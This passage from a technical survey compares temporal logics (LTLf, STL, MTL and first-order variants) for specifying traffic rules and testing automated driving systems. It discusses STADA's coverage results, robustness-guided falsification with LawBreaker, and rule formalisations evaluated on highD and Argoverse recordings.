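Most traffic rules matter only when vehicles are close together, so STADA controls the speed of the other vehicles during the run. A vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle slows down and one behind it speeds up, in proportion to the gap along the road. The formula printed in the paper has a sign error, so if both gains are positive, it makes a vehicle speed up whether it is ahead or behind. After the run, SceneFlow's monitor checks whether the precondition came true and can then check the whole rule.

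### How much of a precondition the tests cover

A precondition can come true in several ways, and a test suite may reach some and miss others. In the rule against following too closely, the propositions *tooClose*, *sameLane* and *behind* must not all be true in one state but must all be true in the next. "Not all true" is an "or" with three parts, so splitting it gives seven cases, depending on which propositions change. Saha and colleagues judge four of the seven to be physically possible. They measure coverage in three ways:

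- *cov₁* counts the distinct configurations that occurred in at least one run.
- *cov₂* counts only configurations in which exactly one proposition changes, such as a gap that shrinks while the lane stays the same. It is modelled on a criterion from software testing which requires each condition to affect the outcome on its own. A fault in handling one proposition can stay hidden if several always change together.
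- *cov₃* records whether a rule's precondition came true at all.

The researchers used eight preconditions from SceneFlow's Virginia rules and a relaxed variant of one of them. The eight produced 20 relational graphs. Each graph had two starting scenes, and each scene had two sets of routes, which made 80 simulations. The table compares STADA with three other methods. It shows both results where the two driving systems, Interfuser and TransFuser++, gave different ones.

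| Method | Configurations (of 15) | Single changes (of 13) | Preconditions reached (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STADA | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Random placement with ten times as many vehicles | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Random placement | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Scenic programs written by a language model | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

STADA's lead is clear, but it is smaller when each rule counts once. Two rules about following account for eight of the 15 configurations, and the relaxed variant accounts for one of STADA's 12. Of the eight original preconditions, STADA reached six and crowded random traffic reached four. STADA passed the final coverage of crowded random traffic after 10 to 12 simulations. It could have been faster, because six of the 20 graphs describe physically impossible changes, and 24 of the 80 simulations were aimed at them.

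Random placement is a weak baseline because it ignores the rule being tested. A tester checking the first-come rule would put two cars near a stop sign, but the study does not compare STADA with scenes that an expert designed by hand. It does show that adding more traffic is a poor substitute for generating scenes for a specific rule. Few junctions in CARLA have stop signs, and crowded roads leave less room to change lanes.

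The language-model result is out of date. It comes from prompting GPT-4-0613, a 2023 model, once for each rule. Only three of its eight programs compiled, and the researchers counted the 44 missing simulations as empty. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six current models to draft formal descriptions of common pre-crash situations. Only 61 of the 698 first drafts could not run at all, but even after automatic checks and repairs, only 152 attempts produced a valid scene. The models often confined a vehicle to the ego vehicle's own road when it should have crossed the ego vehicle's path. The task and the language differ from STADA's, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that current models have more trouble with the geometry of a scene than with syntax.

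### The situations STADA could not produce

Three configurations never occurred, including one way of starting to follow an emergency vehicle too closely. For that rule, STADA produced all three cases in which only one proposition changes, so the missing case must be the one in which several propositions change within the same twentieth of a second.

Another precondition required both cars to arrive at a junction simultaneously, which at 20 Hz means within the same 0.05 seconds. None of the methods achieved this. Saha and colleagues then replaced the X in the precondition with F, so that both cars only had to be at the junction at some later time. STADA met this version with gaps of 3 states (0.15 seconds) for TransFuser++ and 8 states (0.4 seconds) for Interfuser.

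The change made the precondition reachable, but it also changed the rule. With F, the ego vehicle could arrive ten seconds before a car on its right and still satisfy the precondition. The rule would then require the ego vehicle to give way, while the first-come rule requires the other car to wait. Using a half-second tolerance in both rules would avoid the conflict, because both of STADA's near-ties would count as ties and the ten-second gap would not.

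The remaining failure was in overtaking another vehicle using the opposing lane. STADA planned routes through that lane, but both driving systems stayed behind the vehicle in front because their training had not covered this manoeuvre. This looks like strong vacuity, since a car that never overtakes cannot break a rule about overtaking. A tester could confirm this by replacing the driving system with a simple route-following controller. If that controller meets the precondition in the same scene, then the scene allows the rule to apply, and the tested system is the reason it never did.

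Preconditions that depend on what the ego vehicle does later have another weakness. The rule for overtaking a bicycle is

$$(\textit{behindBike} \wedge \textit{safeDistance} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\textit{inFront}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,(\textit{safeDistance}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{inFront})$$

Suppose the car hits the bicycle while trying to overtake it, and the run ends there. The car never gets in front, so the precondition is false and the run satisfies the rule vacuously despite the collision. Dropping F *inFront* from the precondition and replacing U with weak until would fix this. The rule would then also apply to a car that only follows the bicycle, which is reasonable, since that car should keep its distance too.

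All of STADA's results are counts of preconditions reached. The study does not report how often the two systems then broke the rules, so it is unknown whether 12 configurations expose more faults than five. A configuration also counts as covered after a single run, in one town at clear noon. Repeating the encounter at night or at twice the speed would not raise the score, although the car might fail only under those conditions.

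### Searching recorded drives

Testers can also look for situations that have already happened. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* uses LTLf formulas as search queries. Its researchers changed SceneFlow's monitor so that it reports where a formula is satisfied instead of where it is violated. Their query for a car that cuts in from the right describes three stages:

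$$\varphi_1 \wedge \big(\varphi_1\ \mathbf{U}\ (\varphi_2 \wedge (\varphi_2\ \mathbf{U}\ (\varphi_3 \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\neg\varphi_3)))\big)$$

In $\varphi_1$ the other car drives in the adjacent right-hand lane, in $\varphi_2$ it is partly in front of the ego vehicle, and in $\varphi_3$ it is directly ahead and close. The last part of the query requires the other car to stop being close, so the query marks both the beginning and the end of the episode. Each stage must immediately follow the previous one.

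The 850 recordings from Argoverse 2 amount to about three and a half hours of driving. The search found these numbers of episodes:

| | Following another vehicle | Cutting in from the right |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 1,304 | 55 |
| On a wet road | 114 | 7 |
| Lead vehicle brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 65 | 3 |
| In rain or snow, or on an icy road | 0 | 0 |

No recording showed a school bus stopped with its stop sign out, the situation in which the Waymo failed in Austin, so the researchers added seven dashcam videos from the internet. A Google vision-language model recognised the extended sign in all seven, but it also reported an extended sign in seven recordings that had none.

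Real recordings show how often a situation arises in the places and conditions they cover. STADA cannot measure this because it steers the traffic towards the rule. Recordings are less useful for testing a new system because the recorded car cannot respond differently. The two methods work well together because both start from an LTLf formula. A tester can search the recordings using a rule's precondition as a query and, if the situation does not appear, generate it in a simulator.

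### Computing a scene from its specification

STADA only makes a precondition more likely to come true. Other programs calculate vehicle movements that satisfy a specification. Klischat and Althoff, in *Synthesizing Traffic Scenarios from Formal Specifications for Testing Automated Vehicles*, convert a specification and a map into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the problem has no solution, no scene on that map can satisfy the specification. Checking this before simulation might have prevented STADA's 24 runs on impossible graphs.

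Computation time usually limits test generation, because it typically grows exponentially with the number of vehicles and the length of the scene. *Synthesizing Traffic Scenarios from Formal Specifications Using Reachability Analysis*, by Finkeldei and Althoff, presents a method that first computes which positions each vehicle can reach. They report that the time then grows only linearly. The method can also handle specifications such as traffic rules. *Scenario Factory 2.0*, by Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues, combines synthesis with a search for failures in an open-source program.

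*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) starts from OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry language in which a tester describes the stages of a manoeuvre without saying how to carry them out. A logic solver plans the manoeuvre on a grid with cells one metre long and one lane wide. A motion planner turns the plan into realistic driving, and a monitor rejects any run that departs from the description. All 70 runs in the basic experiment, ten for each of seven descriptions, passed the monitor, but they were very similar to one another because the solver tends to change only the last step of its previous plan. Randomly varying the starting distances and other parameters made the scenes more diverse, but some runs then failed the monitor's check and others timed out.

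RoadLogic's perfect score is not comparable with STADA's 12 out of 15. In RoadLogic, the same motion planner drives every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, which would be the one under test. In STADA, the ego vehicle is controlled by a driving system that makes its own decisions. If a tester used such a system in RoadLogic, the ego vehicle might not overtake when the test requires it, as happened with Interfuser and TransFuser++.

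Any method that steers other vehicles towards the ego vehicle can create a test that no driver could pass. Zeng and colleagues guard against this in scenes where another vehicle cuts in or brakes sharply. They first plan that vehicle's movement as if the ego vehicle has not yet reacted, then plan the ego vehicle's response. In all 284 valid scenes from their main experiment, a car that held its course until shortly after the danger became visible could avoid a crash by braking at 2 metres per second squared or less. Planners trained on driving data failed more often in the generated scenes than in the originals, so the added difficulty exposed real weaknesses. STADA has no such check. Before blaming the tested system for a violation, a tester should replay the run to see whether the vehicles whose speed STADA was adjusting left the system any lawful manoeuvre.

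## Comparison with signal temporal logic

A generator has to work with distances in metres and deadlines in seconds to create a scene in which another vehicle brakes sharply but a crash remains avoidable. LTLf counts time in samples, and its formulas can refer to distances only through propositions that the user defines. Zeng and colleagues therefore wrote their scenes in signal temporal logic (STL), whose formulas apply directly to measured quantities. Besides a verdict on whether a run satisfies a formula, STL provides a number called the robustness, which measures how close the run came to the opposite verdict.

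*Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci et al., 2025) defines an STL trace as a list of pairs $(t_1, x_1), \dots, (t_n, x_n)$, each consisting of a time and the values measured then. STL's grammar is close to that of LTLf, but comparisons of the form $f(x) > 0$ replace atomic propositions, and the operators U, F and G can each carry a time interval *I*.

The function *f* turns the measured values into one number. If the required gap to the car ahead is 4 metres, *f* is the gap minus 4. The interval *I* is in seconds, so $\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}$ means "within the next three seconds". An operator without an interval has no time limit.

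The robustness ρ of a formula at time *t* follows from the robustness of its parts:

- For $f(x) > 0$ it is the value of *f* at time *t*.
- For ¬φ it is −ρ(φ).
- For "and" it is the smaller of the two values, and for "or" the larger.
- For $\mathbf{G}_I\,\varphi$ it is the smallest value of ρ(φ) in the interval, and for $\mathbf{F}_I\,\varphi$ the largest.
- For "until" it is

$$\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_I\,\varphi_2,\, t) = \max_{t' \in t+I}\ \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2, t'),\ \min_{t \le t'' < t'} \rho(\varphi_1, t'')\Big)$$

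A positive result means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative result means that it violates it. Here is the rule G(*gap* > 4) on two short runs:

| Gaps in metres | Gap minus 4 | Robustness | LTLf verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 4.5, 5 | 5, 2, 0.5, 1 | +0.5 | true |
| 9, 6, 3.9, 5 | 5, 2, −0.1, 1 | −0.1 | false |

LTLf gives the first run the same verdict as a run with a constant gap of 50 metres, and the second run the same verdict as a crash. From the robustness, a tester can see that the first run was half a metre from a violation, so that run is a good starting point for the next test.

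### Order in both logics

STL handles numerical constraints, but like LTLf it also has "until", so it can express that one thing must happen before another. Standard STL lacks the X ("next") operator because continuous time has no next moment.

Reimann, Mansion and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, used STL largely for order. ISO 34502 is an international standard for testing automated vehicles, which grew out of joint work by Japanese car manufacturers. For motorways, it lists 24 situations in which another vehicle can endanger the tested one. They combine three kinds of road (main carriageway, merge and exit), two behaviours of the tested vehicle (keeping or changing lane) and four of the other vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, approaching fast from behind, or driving slowly ahead). The formula for a slow vehicle ahead is, in simplified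 form,

$$\textit{initSafe} \wedge \textit{otherAhead} \wedge (\textit{keepsLane}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{danger}) \wedge (\textit{otherSlower}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{danger})$$

The condition *initSafe* requires a short period without danger at the start. Without it, a trace that began in danger would immediately satisfy both "until" formulas, whatever the vehicles did. The LTLf formalisation of the German rule on passing has the same weakness.

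*Danger* means that two vehicles are closer than the distances set by responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a published model of safe driving. Along the road, the distance for a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$ is

$$d = \max\Big(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big)$$

In this formula, ρ is the rear driver's reaction time, *a* is the maximum acceleration during that time, $b_{\min}$ is the rear car's comfortable braking and $b_{\max}$ is the front car's maximum braking. Reimann and colleagues set these to 0.6 seconds and 5, 6 and 8 metres per second squared, to match the German half-speedometer rule. When both cars travel at 100 km/h, the formula gives a distance of 48 metres, compared with 50 under the rule.

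They evaluated seven of the 24 formulas on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings show only main carriageways, and the program could handle only two vehicles at a time. In 32,398 traces, danger arose between two cars after a safe start. A literal reading of the standard matched 74.2 per cent of these traces. The share rose to 96.1 per cent when the formulas also covered braking or accelerating vehicles, not only slower or faster ones, and used a looser definition of "ahead". Requiring danger to last 0.6 seconds changed these shares by less than one percentage point. False alarms were impossible because every formula contains the definition of danger that the researchers used to select the traces. The formulas matched only about a quarter of all dangerous traces, including those without a safe start, because they required a safe start and many vehicles were already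 too close when the recording began.

All these results are counts of true and false. The study needed real-valued distances to define danger, but it did not need robustness.

### The first-come rule in STL

For two given cars, the first-come rule is short in STL. Let $\textit{here}_A$ be +1 while car A is at the junction and −1 otherwise, and likewise for car B. Let *b* be the distance in metres from B's front bumper to the edge of the junction, which is negative once B is inside. The rule is

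$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\textit{here}_A > 0 \wedge \textit{here}_B < 0) \rightarrow ((b > 0)\ \mathbf{U}\ (\textit{here}_A < 0))\big)$$

If A is at the junction before B has arrived, B must stay out until A has gone. The formula works equally well in LTLf with propositions in place of the signals. It also detects a violation when a car drives straight in on arrival, which SceneFlow's version misses. However, Reimann and colleagues point out that STL cannot bind variables, so it has no counterpart to symbolic entities, and a tester needs a separate formula for each ordered pair of cars.

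A popular shortcut is to give the formula a ready-made priority signal. Let *p* be +1 while some other vehicle has priority over B, and −1 otherwise:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((p > 0) \rightarrow ((b > 0)\ \mathbf{U}\ (p < 0))\big)$$

The robustness of this formula depends on how close B comes to the junction, or how far it enters, before the other vehicle gives up priority:

| What B does before the other vehicle has gone | Robustness |
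|---|---|
| Stops 6 m short of the junction | +1 |
| Stops 0.8 m short | +0.8 |
| Creeps 0.2 m over the edge | −0.2 |
| Enters by 2 m | −1 |
| Enters by 6 m | −1 |

All the variation comes from the distance. The priority signal only caps the result at +1 and −1, and the cap is arbitrary. With a signal of ±10, the first and last rows would be +6 and −6. If the formula also replaced the distance with a true-or-false signal, only +1 and −1 would remain, which is equivalent to pass and fail. The distance also isn't a good measure of yielding, because a car that stops six metres back doesn't yield any better than one that stops at the line. A more useful margin would be the time between the first car's departure and the second car's entry. Standard robustness does not measure this, but *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues,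 2026) lists several variants of robustness that measure time.

The shortcut also leaves open who has priority. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, used it for Article 52 of the Chinese traffic regulations, which covers junctions without traffic lights. Under that article, drivers yield to traffic from the right, turning vehicles yield to those going straight, and vehicles turning right yield to oncoming ones turning left. The formula contains none of this:

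$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\textit{noLight} \wedge \textit{junctionAhead}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}((\textit{speed} < 0.5)\ \mathbf{U}\ \neg\textit{priorityVehicleAhead})\big)$$

The program that computes *priorityVehicleAhead* encodes the article's content, and checking the formula cannot reveal a mistake in that program. The formula is also lenient because it is satisfied as soon as the signal becomes false within the interval. A car that cuts in front of a priority vehicle can therefore satisfy the formula if that vehicle is no longer "ahead" soon enough. The lack of violations of this rule in Sun and colleagues' results is thus weak evidence that the tested system yields correctly.

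### Seconds and samples

STL has a clearer advantage on duration. The limit on time spent in a junction becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\textit{inJunction} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}\,\neg\textit{inJunction})$$

and the formula stays the same at 2 Hz and 20 Hz, whereas the LTLf version needs a new sample count and a new automaton. Zeng and colleagues give this as one reason for choosing STL, since the same specification then works with any step length.

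In practice, formulas in signal temporal logic can still depend on the sampling rate. In one of their scenes, a driver can notice that the car ahead is braking once it has slowed by more than 2 metres per second squared for 0.4 seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, that is four samples, which span only 0.3 seconds from first to last. The clause that rules out earlier braking therefore uses the interval [0, 0.3]. At 20 Hz, eight samples would span 0.35 seconds, so the interval's upper bound would have to change. Sun and colleagues describe the bound of 2 in their traffic-light formulas as two time steps, which ties it to the sampling rate even though their language allows real time.

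Counting time in samples loses no information that STL would keep, because an STL monitor reading the same recording also has no data from between the samples. STL is more convenient because its time bounds are in seconds. A program can convert seconds to samples for LTLf, but someone has to remember to rerun it whenever the sampling rate changes.

STL does not solve the problem of recordings that end too early. Zeng and colleagues cut off every interval at the end of the recording. If a car has three seconds to stop and the recording ends after one second, the duty counts as broken, as it would in LTLf.

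### Tools for each logic

The main tool for LTLf is the finite automaton, which checks a recording sample by sample. STL's numerical values are better suited to optimisation programs, which search for the inputs that maximise or minimise a value.

*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* uses both LTL and STL for planning. The method first divides the map into a grid and expresses "reach the goal and avoid all obstacles" in LTL. A model checker, which searches every possible sequence of moves, then tests the claim that no path satisfies this formula. If such a path exists, the checker returns the shortest one as a counterexample, and this becomes the route. An optimiser then calculates accelerations that follow the route while keeping STL robustness above a chosen minimum. The researchers had earlier used STL alone, which took much longer to compute.

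### How robustness guides a search

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines falsification as finding a starting condition and inputs for which the simulated run violates an STL formula. With robustness, this becomes a search for the lowest score. Suppose a run scores +0.5 on the gap rule, and moving another vehicle one metre closer at the start lowers the score to +0.2. The search keeps the change and tries a further one. Under LTLf both runs pass, so the search would have no basis for choosing which to build on.

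LawBreaker, a 2022 tool by Sun and colleagues, applied this idea to traffic law. It tested Baidu's Apollo 5.0 and 6.0, released in 2019 and 2020, in the LGSVL simulator. The simulator gave Apollo the exact positions of other road users, so camera and sensor errors did not affect the results.

The tool first lists the different ways to break a rule. For G((*a* ∨ *b*) → *c*), these are F(*a* ∧ ¬*c*) and F(*b* ∧ ¬*c*). For each one, it then looks for a run that satisfies the formula, so a higher score is better in this search. For a speed limit of 80 km/h, the formula for a violation is F(*speed* > 80), and a run that peaks at 85 scores +5. A genetic algorithm keeps the tests that come closest to each violation not yet found, combines them, and randomly changes positions, speeds, weather, time of day and types of road user.

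Sun and colleagues tested Apollo against 24 provisions of the Chinese regulations, counting numbered sub-rules separately. Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of them, and Apollo 5.0 broke 12 of those 14. Accidents also occurred in 173 tests, 96 of them with version 6.0. Apollo sometimes drove fast in heavy rain or fog, or hit a large vehicle while overtaking it. In one test it reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red.

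Some of the 14 are not offences. Under Article 38, vehicles "are allowed to pass" on green, but the formula turns this permission into a duty by requiring a car to be moving within two time steps if no priority traffic is in the way. A car that stands still at a green light therefore violates the formula, even if it is behind a stationary vehicle. Sun and colleagues classify such cases as inefficient driving.

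The guided search was better than random testing, but not by much. Each search ran 420 tests, and the table shows how many of 82 possible violations it found, averaged over four searches:

| Scene | Apollo 6.0, guided | Apollo 6.0, random | Apollo 5.0, guided | Apollo 5.0, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction with traffic lights | 25 | 21.25 | 23.5 | 21.25 |
| Slow and stationary vehicles ahead | 25 | 20.25 | 16.25 | 14.75 |
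| Crossroads with two-way traffic | 23.5 | 18.75 | 24.5 | 23.75 |

Guidance helped in all six comparisons, with an average of 23 violations found compared with 20 without it. The gain was probably small partly because many of the tool's variables, including the priority signal, are either true or false and so can't guide the search.

Recent work uses robustness in other ways. Zeng and colleagues use it to edit a traffic scene directly, by calculating how each small change in a vehicle's movement would affect the result. Their method used one set of parameters for all types of scene, yet its rate of valid scenes was 14 percentage points higher than that of a conventional objective tuned separately for each type. Nesterini and colleagues learn STL formulas that predict a safety violation from a car's own sensor data. They combine several formulas into one monitor through their robustness values,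 and found the monitor more accurate than existing methods in two driving studies.

### Objections to robustness

Taking a minimum may mean comparing numbers with different units. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff define cutting in using the smaller of a distance in metres and an angle in radians. They divide each quantity by the largest value they expect, so that every result lies between −1 and 1. The maximum is 200 metres along the road, 20 metres sideways and about 69 metres per second for speed. This removes the units, but the weight of each quantity now depends on its maximum. One metre sideways counts as much as ten metres along the road, and the half-metre margin in the gap example shrinks to 0.0025. Zeng and colleagues also scale each quantity. Neither scaling changes the sign, so the verdict stays the same, but the search may take a different direction.

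A minimum also depends only on its smallest term. Suppose a rule requires a gap of more than 4 metres and a speed below 14 metres per second, and a car drives at 17. Without scaling, the score is −3 whether the gap is 50 metres or 4.1, so it cannot guide a search for tailgating. The same happens over time, since a car that is 10 centimetres too close scores −0.1 whether this lasts for one sample or a minute.

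One remedy is to keep the numbers separate, as LawBreaker does by pursuing each way of breaking a rule individually. Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks to predict whether a motorway driver would break a rule within the next four seconds. For every rule and type of network, the best set of inputs included the robustness of the individual conditions. Halder and colleagues list other remedies, including averages over time and measures that combine a violation's size and duration.

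Halder and colleagues find that suitable weights for rules depend heavily on the scene, so adding up weighted scores is risky when several rules conflict. They rank the rules instead and compare the most important one first. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives each rule a weight and adds the weights of all the rules a run breaks. In its example, a collision counts 8 and too little clearance on the right counts 1, so a run with both scores 9. This method avoids mixing units, but a clearance one centimetre too small adds as much to the total as one a metre too small.

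Search programs have a further difficulty, because nested minima and maxima make the score jump from depending on one term to depending on another. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* gives this as a reason why many falsification tools use trial-and-error methods that do not need a slope. Zeng and colleagues do use slopes, so they replace the minimum of values $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with a smooth approximation:

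$$-\zeta \log \sum_j e^{-v_j/\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = 0.1$$

For the four margins in the first run of the gap example, the smooth approximation gives 0.499 instead of the true minimum, 0.5. The approximation is never higher than the true minimum, so a scene with a positive smooth score also satisfies the exact formula. But a scene that narrowly satisfies the formula can get a negative smooth score. For example, two margins of 0.05 give −0.02. Zeng and colleagues therefore use the smooth version only to improve a scene, and the exact one to decide whether to accept it.

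Smoothing does not help where the score is flat. If a rule about school buses uses a signal that is +1 when a bus is loading nearby and −1 otherwise, every test without a bus loading nearby gets the same score, whether the nearest one was 50 metres too far away or on the other side of town. The usual fix is to replace the signal with a distance. For "in the same lane", Gressenbuch and Althoff used the number of metres a car would have to move sideways to enter or leave the lane. The colour of a traffic light and the order of arrival have no natural distance. For rules that depend on them, it is more promising to build the required situation directly, as STADA does, and use robustness to vary the distances and speeds within it.

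### Numbers in discrete-time logics

LTLf's lack of a margin is a fair objection when the logic is used for search, but a much weaker one when a tester only wants a verdict, such as whether the car waited its turn. Halder and colleagues note that planners based on LTL have to add their own measure of violation because the logic does not supply one.

The two logics are also closer in practice than in their definitions. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes LTL formulas whose basic statements are already numerical comparisons, such as a speed below 30 miles per hour. An evaluator can easily keep the difference from 30 instead of only its sign. The program that fills in a table from the last row upwards can then store numbers instead of true and false, and take minima and maxima instead of "and" and "or".

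Gressenbuch and Althoff took this step for three German motorway rules. They kept most of the logical structure of an earlier true-or-false version, which Althoff had co-written, and redefined the basic conditions as numbers. Their version of STL uses discrete time steps, as LTLf does. A tester can keep an LTLf formula and its automaton for the verdict, and compute robustness from the same recording for searches that use it.

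Which logic is more convenient therefore depends on the rule:

| Kind of rule | LTLf | STL | More convenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival: the first car at the junction goes first | Small automaton with a clear verdict; SceneFlow adds symbolic entities | Can express the same order with "until", but needs a formula for each pair of cars; true-or-false signals give no useful margin | LTLf with symbolic entities |
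| Distance: keep at least 4 m from the car ahead | Pass or fail, with the threshold inside the proposition | Margin in metres, which can guide a search | STL |
| Duration: leave the junction within 5 seconds | Counts samples, so the formula changes with the sampling rate | Limit in seconds; standard robustness does not measure how late the car was | STL |
| Speed: stay below the limit | Pass or fail, which is enough for a verdict | Margin in metres per second, which can guide a search | Either for a verdict, STL for a search |

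## Comparison with metric, first-order and spatial logics

A tester who needs time limits in seconds but no robustness values can use metric temporal logic (MTL) instead of STL. MTL keeps the true-or-false propositions of LTLf and allows a time interval on each temporal operator. Other languages add variables for vehicles, operators for space, or a better way to handle exceptions.

### Time limits with true-or-false propositions

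When another car cuts in, a careful driver may suddenly be too close to it. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, give the driver three seconds to restore the distance. With shortened names, their rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\textit{sameLane} \wedge \textit{ahead} \wedge \neg\mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}\,\textit{cutInStarts}) \rightarrow \textit{safeDistance}\big)$$

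With this interval, the past operator O means "at some point in the last three seconds". The ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from every car ahead in its lane, except one that has just begun to cut in.

LTLf with past operators can express the same rule at a fixed sampling rate, but only with a long chain of nested operators. For such recordings, MTL is more convenient than LTLf but not more expressive. However, MTL makes it harder to check whether a set of rules contradicts itself. For infinite sequences with real-valued times, no algorithm can do this for every set of MTL formulas. This problem does not arise when checking a finished recording against the rules.

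The rule also depends on the proposition that a car is cutting in, which is true while the car occupies more than one lane and points towards the ego vehicle's lane. If the car's measured heading wavers during the manoeuvre, the cut-in seems to start again, and the ego vehicle gets another three seconds.

Maierhofer and colleagues wrote nine motorway rules, based on the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They checked eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from the highD recordings:

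| Rule | Time limit in the formula | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 3 seconds | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | none | 77.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | none | 94.9% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | none | 99.2% |
| Do not impede traffic | none | 99.8% |
| Do not stop | none | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | none | 100% |
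| Leave a lane for emergency vehicles in a jam | none | 100% |
| All eight rules | | 36.6% |

The emergency lane result is vacuous because the situation never arose. The low figure for safe distance is more surprising, because the threshold is lenient for cars at equal speeds. At 100 km/h the formula requires about 10 metres, while the half-speedometer rule requires 50. The formula assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits an automated car better than a human driver. The required distance grows quickly when the rear vehicle is faster, reaching about 53 metres for a car at 130 km/h behind a truck at 80 km/h. So many of the violations probably came from drivers closing in on slower traffic.

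Only one of the nine motorway rules contains a time limit, so the other eight would look the same in LTLf. Time limits matter more at junctions. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, needed them in four of five rules. Three of these, on right before left, priority signs and left turns, share a definition of endangering another vehicle. Part of it is

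$$\textit{inConflictArea}(\textit{other}) \rightarrow \neg\mathbf{F}_{[0,0.5]}\,\textit{inConflictArea}(\textit{ego})$$

The conflict area is the part of the junction where the two paths cross. The ego vehicle must enter it at least half a second after the other vehicle leaves. Standard STL robustness does not measure this gap, and MTL can only be used to check whether it was long enough.

The fourth rule with a time limit covers stop signs:

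$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\textit{passesLine} \wedge \textit{stopSign} \wedge \neg\textit{trafficLight}) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}(\textit{lineAhead} \wedge \textit{standing})\big)$$

The MTL formula requires that a car crossing the line has, at some earlier point, stood within a metre of it for three seconds. This closes several gaps in SGSM's stop-sign rule. The formula covers cars that were already approaching when the recording began, and it doesn't count stops made after the line or further back in a queue. But these improvements come from checking what the car did before it crossed, which LTLf with past operators can do equally well. Only the three-second duration needs MTL, and the researchers chose that number themselves.

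In recordings from two German junctions, about 90 per cent of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, but this figure includes the majority, which never passed the sign. More than a fifth of the vehicles that did pass it must therefore have broken the rule. Violators typically rolled through slowly, and some stopped on or just after the line. In simulations with randomly behaving traffic, about 18 per cent of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

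Maierhofer and colleagues argue that LTL covers fewer rules because it cannot express a duration, although counting samples works around this when the sampling rate is fixed. Their own rules have a larger gap in coverage, since they leave out pedestrians, cyclists and buses and assume that the ego vehicle has a clear view of the junction.

### Variables for vehicles and values

Maierhofer and colleagues evaluate many of their formulas once for every other vehicle. In statements such as "there is a stationary vehicle ahead", the "there is" is part of a proposition and does not appear in the formula. First-order temporal logic formulas can contain the quantifiers "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃), including inside temporal operators. SceneFlow formulas use only "for every", always at the front.

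The difference matters for a car that waits at an all-way stop for no reason. Let *waits*(*b*) mean that car *b* has stood at the junction for more than three seconds. A rule against needless waiting is then

$$\forall b:\ \mathbf{G}\,\big(\textit{waits}(b) \rightarrow \exists a:\ (\textit{at}(a) \wedge \mathbf{O}\,(\textit{at}(a) \wedge \neg\textit{at}(b)))\big)$$

While *b* waits, some car that arrived before it must still be at the junction. This need not be the same car throughout, so the person writing the formula cannot choose it in advance. For a finished recording with 12 cars, someone using LTLf could replace ∃ with an "or" of 11 statements for each waiting car. The first-order formula is much shorter, but checking it takes no less computation, because the monitor still has to compare the cars' arrivals.

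Schallau, Schmid and colleagues (2025) used Counting Metric First-Order Temporal Binding Logic in *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. This logic has "always" and "eventually" operators with time intervals, plus two operators that LTLf lacks.

The minimum prevalence operator requires a statement to hold in at least a given share of the samples. A finite automaton cannot check "at least half of the samples" for recordings of every length, because it would have to count without limit. The operator could help with unreliable perception. For example, a rule could treat a stop sign as present if the software detects it in at least 80 per cent of the samples over half a second.

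Binding stores a current value under a name, so that the formula can compare later values with it. Many traffic codes forbid a driver to speed up while another vehicle is overtaking. With binding, written ↓, the rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\textit{overtakingStarts} \rightarrow\ \downarrow_{s = \textit{speed}} ((\textit{speed} \le s)\ \mathbf{W}\ \textit{overtakingEnds})\big)$$

LTLf cannot store *s*, so the recorder would have to supply a proposition such as "faster than when the overtaking began", which again keeps history outside the formula.

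Schallau and colleagues tested three one-tenth-scale model cars that drove in a platoon for 30 laps. Each following car used the position, speed and other data broadcast by the car in front. The broadcast rules, adapted from a European standard, required a car to send a new message whenever its speed had changed by more than 0.05 metres per second since its last message. The monitor stored the car's speed at each message and compared later speeds with it.

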